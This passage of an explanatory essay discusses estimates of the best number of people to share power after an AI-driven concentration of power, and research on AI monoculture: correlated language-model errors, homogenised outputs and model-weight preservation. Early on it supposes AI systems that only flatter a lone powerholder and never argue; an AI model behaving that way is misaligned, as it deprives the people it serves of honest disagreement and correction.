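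Smaller groups might make side deals instead. In Forethought's example, twenty people, two from each of ten countries, value copies of themselves at 1, their nation's glory at 0.8 and a universal good at 0.11. Forethought expects each pair of compatriots to fund national glory, which would give them 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 each. If all twenty funded the universal good together, they would get 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 each. But two people can usually reach an agreement more easily than twenty, so the pairs might still choose the worse deal.

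### Learning from people who disagree

Powerholders may also change one another's values. Someone who seizes power alone may be surrounded only by dependants and flattering AI systems that won't argue with her. Forethought expects most of the benefit of independent critics to come from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. But the powerholders have to talk to each other rather than retreat into separate circles of admirers.

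A larger group of powerholders may include someone who champions a rare moral insight. For example, most people might care mainly about consciousness and overlook a completely different kind of good that they would value if somebody explained it. People without power could also argue for it, but they might lack the AI labour to develop their case, and powerholders might ignore them.

If one powerholder has AI systems build the best case for every known value system and invent millions more, there is no need to include the rare people who would champion particular value systems. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, so it sees little benefit to reflection from having more than 10,000 powerholders.

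### Rare destroyers

Having more powerholders also raises the risk that one of them will destroy everything. One might want to expand through space as fast as possible, however wastefully, or might threaten to trigger a catastrophe to extort concessions from the others.

Forethought adds such "destroyers" to its model of bodhisattvas and rivals and assumes that one is enough to reduce the value of the future to zero. If a fraction d of people are destroyers, the earlier expected value is multiplied by almost exactly (1 − d)^N, the chance that there are none. In the table, bodhisattvas and rivals remain at 1 in 10,000 each, and d is 1 in 100,000. The last column assumes only a 10% chance that a lone destroyer could succeed.

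| Powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer ruins everything | 10% chance that one could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | Less than 0.001 | 0.45 |

If one destroyer can certainly ruin everything, the best number of powerholders is about 15,000. In a small group, a new member is far more likely to be the first bodhisattva than a destroyer. Once the group probably includes a bodhisattva, a new member mostly adds the risk of a destroyer.

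Forethought's "wild guess" is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers. In this model, that makes about 10,000 powerholders the best number. Forethought gives this model less weight than the other models because it doubts that one person could do so much damage. Other people would probably foresee the danger, and could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

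Taking all the models together, Forethought estimates that the best number is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. The author thinks the true figure is probably higher, because the models leave out unfairness, the illegitimate ways small groups take power, and the tendency of those methods to select bad people.

### How fragile is the estimate?

People who take power together usually have a lot in common, especially if they work for the same AI company or government. Suppose 10,000 powerholders are divided into a hundred groups of a hundred people with identical values. This leaves only a hundred independent chances of finding a bodhisattva, and the expected value without destroyers falls from 0.43 to 0.01. The number of powerholders therefore overstates the diversity of their values, just as the number of species overstates biodiversity when many species are nearly identical. Forethought considers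 this problem most serious for small groups, so its estimates are probably too optimistic about a coup by a few dozen colleagues.

The result also depends on the assumption that value is linear in resources. If the correct values were resource-satiable and needed only 1% of the resources, 100,000 powerholders would achieve nearly all the possible value rather than half, because they would almost certainly include at least one bodhisattva, who could obtain that 1%.

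Other omitted factors favour smaller numbers. Forethought mentions that moral diversity makes conflict and failures of coordination more likely, but its only explicit model of a downside is the one with destroyers. A million powerholders who could in theory fund a moral public good might spend centuries arguing over the terms. Without a model of conflict and coordination failures, it's hard to be confident that the best number is above the estimated range.

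Support for spreading AI more widely also depends on whether one actor can cause a catastrophe. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that broad access to AI helps defenders. He says he would change his mind if he believed a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction.

The exact range is unreliable because it comes from guesses that span several orders of magnitude, but the comparison between very small and moderately large groups is more reliable. Going from one powerholder to a thousand helps in every model that Forethought considers except the one that counts only destroyers, and it does little harm there if destroyers are rare. Forethought therefore uses the estimate to argue that coups by small groups are a particularly important danger compared with more diffuse concentrations of power,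 such as rising wealth inequality.

### Would reflection lead everyone to the same values?

*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that careful reflection is unlikely to lead everyone to the correct values. If it did, one reflective powerholder would be enough. But if there is a correct moral view, it may be too strange to motivate people, and if there isn't, people who start from different values have little reason to end up in the same place.

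According to the essay, people can reach a very narrow target when they aim for it. Few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers kept working towards flight. But engineers agree on what counts as flying, whereas people who disagree about values may not agree on what counts as progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about partial agreement combined with trade, provided that nobody uses threats that destroy the gains.

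Even a fairly high chance of agreement doesn't make concentrating power a good bet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone would reach the correct values, which would give a future worth 1 however many people were in charge. If they wouldn't, suppose that bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people. Ignoring destroyers, the expected value is about 0.50 with a single powerholder and 0.72 with 10,000. The single powerholder would also have to choose to reflect, and nobody could make her.

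### Values that nobody should preserve

An argument for moral diversity can still exclude Nazis from power. Bailey and Nguyen defend unusual moral visions in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, but only "within reason", which excludes Nazism. Mill's limit also rules out acting on Nazi values, because their holders would harm others. The reason to keep a view that seems mistaken is that it might be right or contain something useful, and this reason is very weak for a view whose main proposal is murder.

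Society can preserve knowledge of a view without giving its followers power or resources. Historians can study fascism, and AI systems could examine its arguments for anything that people with other views have missed. Studying a view works less well when people can evaluate it only by living by it, but Mill would allow such experiments in living only among people who bear the risk themselves.

Somebody still has to decide which values are too harmful, and people have made that decision badly before. Slaveholders considered abolitionists dangerous. Suppose a screening process replaces nine out of ten destroyers with easygoers, but also replaces half the bodhisattvas and half the rivals because it distrusts anyone with unusual aims. Screening lowers the expected value from 0.39 to 0.31 with 10,000 powerholders, but raises it from 0.18 to 0.45 with 100,000. Exclusion is therefore easier to justify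 when a group is already large and the danger is severe. It is also easier to justify when the test concerns harm to others rather than just unusual aims.

### Sharing power whatever the uncertainty

Some people would want to share power even if they knew which values were correct. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball argues that rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. AI could do the soldiers' and officials' work and supply the revenue, so ordinary people might lose their political bargaining power. Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI but gives only his own views, thinks no amount of scientific progress or economic growth would justify the resulting loss of individual autonomy.

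This argument is about people's rights, so a million people with identical values would have as strong a claim to a say as a million who disagreed. It also makes Forethought's range look very small. Even a million powerholders would be only about one in every 8,000 people alive today, and everyone else could reasonably object that they hadn't been consulted.

A defender of expected value might reply that if eight billion people shared control, there would almost certainly be a destroyer among them, and at a rate of 1 in 100,000 there would be about 80,000. But societies already include many people who would like to do terrible things, and mostly respond by restricting weapons and punishing violence, while letting nearly every adult vote. Someone who believes that everyone has a right to share power could likewise limit what any one powerholder can destroy.

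## Are AI models and designs becoming too similar?

Even if a million people with different values shared power, they might all depend on the same AI model, and one flaw in it could spoil all their plans. Using several models helps only if the models differ. Models can have the same design, meaning developers built and trained them in the same way. They can give the same wrong answers to the same questions. They can also produce similar outputs where no answer is wrong, such as the same metaphor in a poem. Models that are similar in one of these ways may differ in another. For example, two models with the same design may make different mistakes because they learned from different data, and models with different designs may learn the same mistake from the same web page.

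### Has AI research narrowed?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) gives three reasons to keep several designs in development. First, if the dominant design turns out to have a serious defect, people will need an alternative. Second, some users need a different design, because a method that learns from enormous datasets suits advertising better than education, which has less data. Third, researchers often make progress by combining ideas from separate traditions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with older methods of searching through possible moves.

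The dominant design is deep learning, in which networks of artificial neurons learn patterns from large datasets. Researchers had many of its main ideas by the 1980s, but it became practical on a large scale only in the 2010s, partly because companies had developed powerful graphics chips for video games. Its success then attracted money, data and better hardware, which made it even more attractive (the increasing returns that Arthur described).

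To find out whether research had narrowed, Klinger and colleagues searched 1.84 million papers that researchers had posted online by August 2020. They identified the papers about AI and used software to sort their vocabulary into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity in three ways. One looked only at how evenly the papers were spread across topics, and another was Weitzman's measure, which looks only at the distances between topics. The third, the Rao–Stirling index, uses both:

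sum over pairs of topics of (share of one) × (share of the other) × (distance between them).

If two topics are a distance of 1 apart, the index is 0.25 when each has half the papers, but only 0.09 when one has 90% of them. Weitzman's measure is the same in both cases, so it can stay high even when some topics have only a few papers.

The measures that accounted for shares rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Most of the rise in Weitzman's measure came earlier, and it then levelled off too. Diversity therefore stopped growing while the field was expanding so fast that 60% of its papers appeared after 2018, but these results don't show a collapse in diversity.

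Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on all three measures. Companies concentrated on subjects like online recommendations, advertising and faster chips, while universities did more work on medical scans, healthcare and law. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each published. Companies still tended to be narrower on the measures that used shares, but most of these estimates were too imprecise to confirm a difference. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest institutions. Company papers received about twice as many citations on average, so their choice of topics may influence other researchers.

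This study measures topics, which are an imperfect guide to designs. A paper on medical scans and a paper on translation count as different topics even if both use the same kind of network, so designs could become more alike while topics become more varied. The data end before most of today's chatbots existed. Klinger and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the diversity they measured may have been unhelpful, for example if academics kept using old methods because they lacked the skills or equipment for better ones.

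### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

It may be a mistake for everyone to use the same model, even if it is the most accurate one available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms hiring from the same candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

Suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates, worth 10, 2 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each firm's recruiters rank the candidates correctly 70% of the time and exactly backwards the rest of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters. An algorithm ranks them correctly 80% of the time and exactly backwards the rest of the time, but it gives both firms the same list.

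If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the best two candidates 80% of the time, for a total of 12. The rest of the time they hire the worst two, for a total of 2. The average is 10. If both firms use their recruiters, both lists are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases, one firm gets the best candidate and the other gets the worst, for a total of 10. The average is 10.26.

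Separate lists are better because the firms miss the best candidate only 9% of the time, compared with 20% when they share the algorithm. But based on the average value of its own hire, neither firm has a reason to keep using its recruiters.

| This firm uses | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| The algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm gains by switching from its recruiters to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both switch, each gets 5.00, down from 5.13 when both used recruiters. The total is highest, at 10.64, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiters, but the firm using recruiters then gets only 4.82.

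The result depends on the numbers. If the algorithm were right 85% of the time, sharing it would be worth 10.5 and both firms should use it. If the middle candidate were worth 5 instead of 2, sharing the original algorithm would also be better, by 13 to 12, because hiring the worst candidate instead of the middle one would lose more value.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the problem can arise in several standard models of how people and algorithms make ranking errors. In another standard model, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking. With fifteen candidates and one kind of error, a firm can do better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. The losses may be small. In one of their cases, sharing the algorithm reduces the total value of the hires by about 4%, and in an example with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to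 0.551. But they can also construct cases where the total goes from positive to negative, because some employees cost more than they produce.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss from monoculture in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that one shared system can do as well as several separate ones by combining their judgements. In the example, a shared service could collect both recruiters' lists and make exactly the hires that the firms would have made separately. In the paper's comparisons, a shared combination of algorithms did best, separate algorithms were a close second, and a single shared algorithm did worst. The benefit therefore comes from independent judgements rather than the number of systems. But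 a break-in or a bad update at a shared service could still affect every firm that uses it.

### People whom every system fails

A firm's average can be acceptable even if some people never get a job. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study what happens when every system a person encounters fails her. They compare how often this happens with how often it would happen if the systems' failures were unrelated:

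(share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.2³, or 0.8%, of suitable applicants are rejected by all three. If they use the same system, 20% are rejected by all three, which is 25 times as many. If the shared system improves until it wrongly rejects only 5%, fewer people are wrongly rejected, but this ratio rises to 400, because separate systems that accurate would almost never all reject the same suitable applicant. The ratio measures how concentrated the failures are, so the failure rate is still needed to tell how many people they affect.

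Bommasani and colleagues tested whether training models on the same data makes them more likely to fail the same people. In one experiment, they used American census records to train separate models to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. Some trials trained the models on the same people's records, and others used different people's records for each model. Error rates were nearly identical, but sharing records generally made the models more likely to fail the same individuals on every task, across the datasets and types of model tested. The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

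Sharing a model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained some image classifiers from scratch and built others on CLIP, a model already trained on a much larger collection of images and text. The classifiers trained from scratch failed on the same pictures more often than those that shared CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch developed the same quirks because they learned only from the small collection of celebrity photographs used for the task.

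These experiments used research datasets and didn't follow real job applicants. Even in real hiring, being rejected by everyone doesn't always mean the hiring process is at fault. If a hundred people apply for ten jobs, at least ninety will get none of them, and someone who hasn't passed the bar exam should be turned down for every job as a lawyer.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

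Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree at least 81% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong.

| Collection of test results | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
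|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points) or had the same base architecture (by 7.6 points). But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

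This makes a second model less useful as a check on the first. Suppose an operator asks two models the same question and investigates only if they disagree. When both are wrong on a Helm question, the operator would investigate 67% of the time if the models' errors were random, but only 40% of the time at the average rate of agreement that Kim and colleagues measured.

Some of the agreement may still result from accuracy. Suppose a question about Australia's capital offers Sydney, Lima and Oslo as wrong answers. If a model with some knowledge of geography gets it wrong, it will probably choose Sydney, while a model with no such knowledge may choose Oslo. Better models could therefore agree on more of their errors because they can rule out absurd answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. A mistake in the official answers would have a similar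 effect, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The models do agree in these cases, but that doesn't always mean they have copied the same flaw.

In another test, the researchers asked 20 language models to rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that used these ratings to interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Even when 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, though some of them may have been a poor match for the job. If the firms had picked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% would have received none. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have received none, because all the firms would have interviewed the same people.

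The results were different when each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. Successful applicants got jobs they liked more when every firm used the same model, because the people at the top of the shared list received many offers and could choose. Applying widely also helped less with a shared model. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms' rankings were random and independent. Firms, however, did worst in the simulations with language models when they all used one randomly chosen model, and best with each company's latest model. The latest models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

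### Do language models write the same things?

Unlike a shared factual error, which is bad for everyone who relies on it, a shared metaphor may be harmless until millions of people use it. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests from real users. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum.

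A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore provide less variety than their number suggests.

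*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores need a better comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a typical similarity of about 0.11, partly because they are about different things. Among answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Two metaphors for time, one about a river and the other about a thief, can score above 0.8.

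They used two methods to identify pairs of answers with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even though the models were using a method meant to make their answers more varied. So the models do seem to repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

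Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied subjects they tried. Some answers listed several metaphors, but among the 617 that gave only one, 85% used a river. Accounting for how often each metaphor appeared, these answers were only as diverse as a set of 1.86 equally common metaphors, although some used other images. People can probably get a different metaphor by asking for one, but most who don't ask will get a river.

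Changing the prompt helped somewhat. When the researchers told models to write like a poet with startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most language models would say, the most common idea's share of the answers fell from 48% to about 34%. These percentages exclude answers that couldn't be classified by idea, which became more common. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase.

People have also compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so it isn't obvious that the models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of those they received came from language models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses were much more similar to each other than people's were. That is better evidence of a loss of variety than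 a high similarity score alone.

It also matters which differences disappear. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. If the opening didn't specify the nurse's sex, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the opening mentioned "the nurse and his partner", the model sometimes made the nurse the woman in the couple. Varied names and settings would not have corrected this, so Rios-Sialer argues that the people affected should help decide which differences to measure. He also notes that developers deliberately make models more alike when they train them to be safe. This similarity is good when it means, for example, that every model refuses to help with a murder.

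### What it takes to preserve a model

Developers who worry about losing variety can keep old models instead of deleting them. Anthropic, for example, committed in November 2025 to preserving model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Storing them is the easy part, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

A model's weights are useless without software that can run them, including the program that converts text into the units the model reads. Someone also needs suitable hardware, or a way to imitate it on newer machines, and the knowledge to put everything together. If the weights are certain to survive for thirty years, but the software, hardware and expertise each have an independent 80% chance of surviving, the model has only about a 51% chance (0.8³) of being usable. Another copy of the weights would not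 raise that chance, but testing the model every year would reveal a missing part while somebody might still know how to replace it.

Preserving a model's design means keeping its training code, the data or a good description of it, and a record of what the developers tried, as well as its weights. The weights alone let people run the model again, but not build a new one in the same way. Deep learning's early ideas survived because researchers kept publishing and teaching them for decades before anyone had chips that could make full use of them. If a research tradition loses its last specialists, an archive of its old models may not be enough to revive it.

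If a company stores copies of a model's weights in five cities, they are protected against fire, but all of them could still be lost if the company goes bankrupt or decides to delete them. Releasing the weights for anyone to download removes that shared risk. According to Bommasani and colleagues, people downloaded BERT, a language model that Google had released, 24 million times in one month in 2022, and no one organisation could now delete every copy. But a developer can release weights without the training data or code, so a model may be safe from loss even though nobody outside the company could build another like it.

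Open release can't be undone, which is a serious drawback if people later discover that the model can help criminals build weapons or break into computers. Private copies are safer in this respect, although each one is another target for thieves. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen. Keeping three copies instead of one cuts the chance of losing them all from 1% to one in a million, but raises the chance that a thief gets at least one from 1% to about 3%. More copies are clearly better if the model is harmless, but with a dangerous model the developer should probably stop at two, which already greatly reduces the risk of loss, and spend money on security instead.

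Old models also vary in how much they add to an archive. Two versions that a company trained a few months apart, on nearly the same data, may be as close as the Eurasian and hooded cranes. An archive with a limited budget could use Weitzman's ranking rule to choose which models to preserve. A popular open model may survive without the archive, while an unusual model from a failing start-up might disappear unless the archive preserves it.

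### Standard designs and useful differences

Like other widely used technologies, standard AI designs tend to get cheaper as more people adopt them. They can also be easier to repair. If a thousand companies use the same system, one update can fix a dangerous flaw for all of them, but if each uses a different system, some may never find the flaws in their own. Common designs also help researchers check each other's results and engineers change jobs. Keeping an old model available to the public costs much more than storing it, because running it takes up chips that could run a better one.

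An operator can often keep these advantages and add diversity only where failures matter most. For example, if a hospital's main model is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors can tell when, they can consult a second model in those cases.

| Second model | Wrong overall | Wrong when the main model is wrong | Cases where both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the main model | 8% | 70% | 7% |
| Less accurate but more independent | 15% | 30% | 3% |

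The less accurate model is the better backup, although it would be a worse main model. To discover this, the hospital has to test both models on the same cases. Buying them from different companies doesn't ensure that they make different errors, as the Google and Writer models show. Kim and colleagues point out that organisations which publish test results could easily track shared errors too, because they already give many models the same questions.

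Preserving whole designs is harder because no single operator gets most of the benefit. Klinger and colleagues suggest that governments could fund neglected lines of research, but describe three obstacles. Officials are tempted to support whichever technology looks most promising now. They know less than the researchers who apply for grants, some of whom will exaggerate how original their work is. Public research budgets are also small compared with those of large technology companies. A government can't match the companies' spending on every alternative, but it may be able to afford computers and salaries for a few groups whose methods would otherwise disappear. It could also pay for tests of things the dominant design does badly, such as learning from very little data, so that researchers can see where a promising alternative does better.
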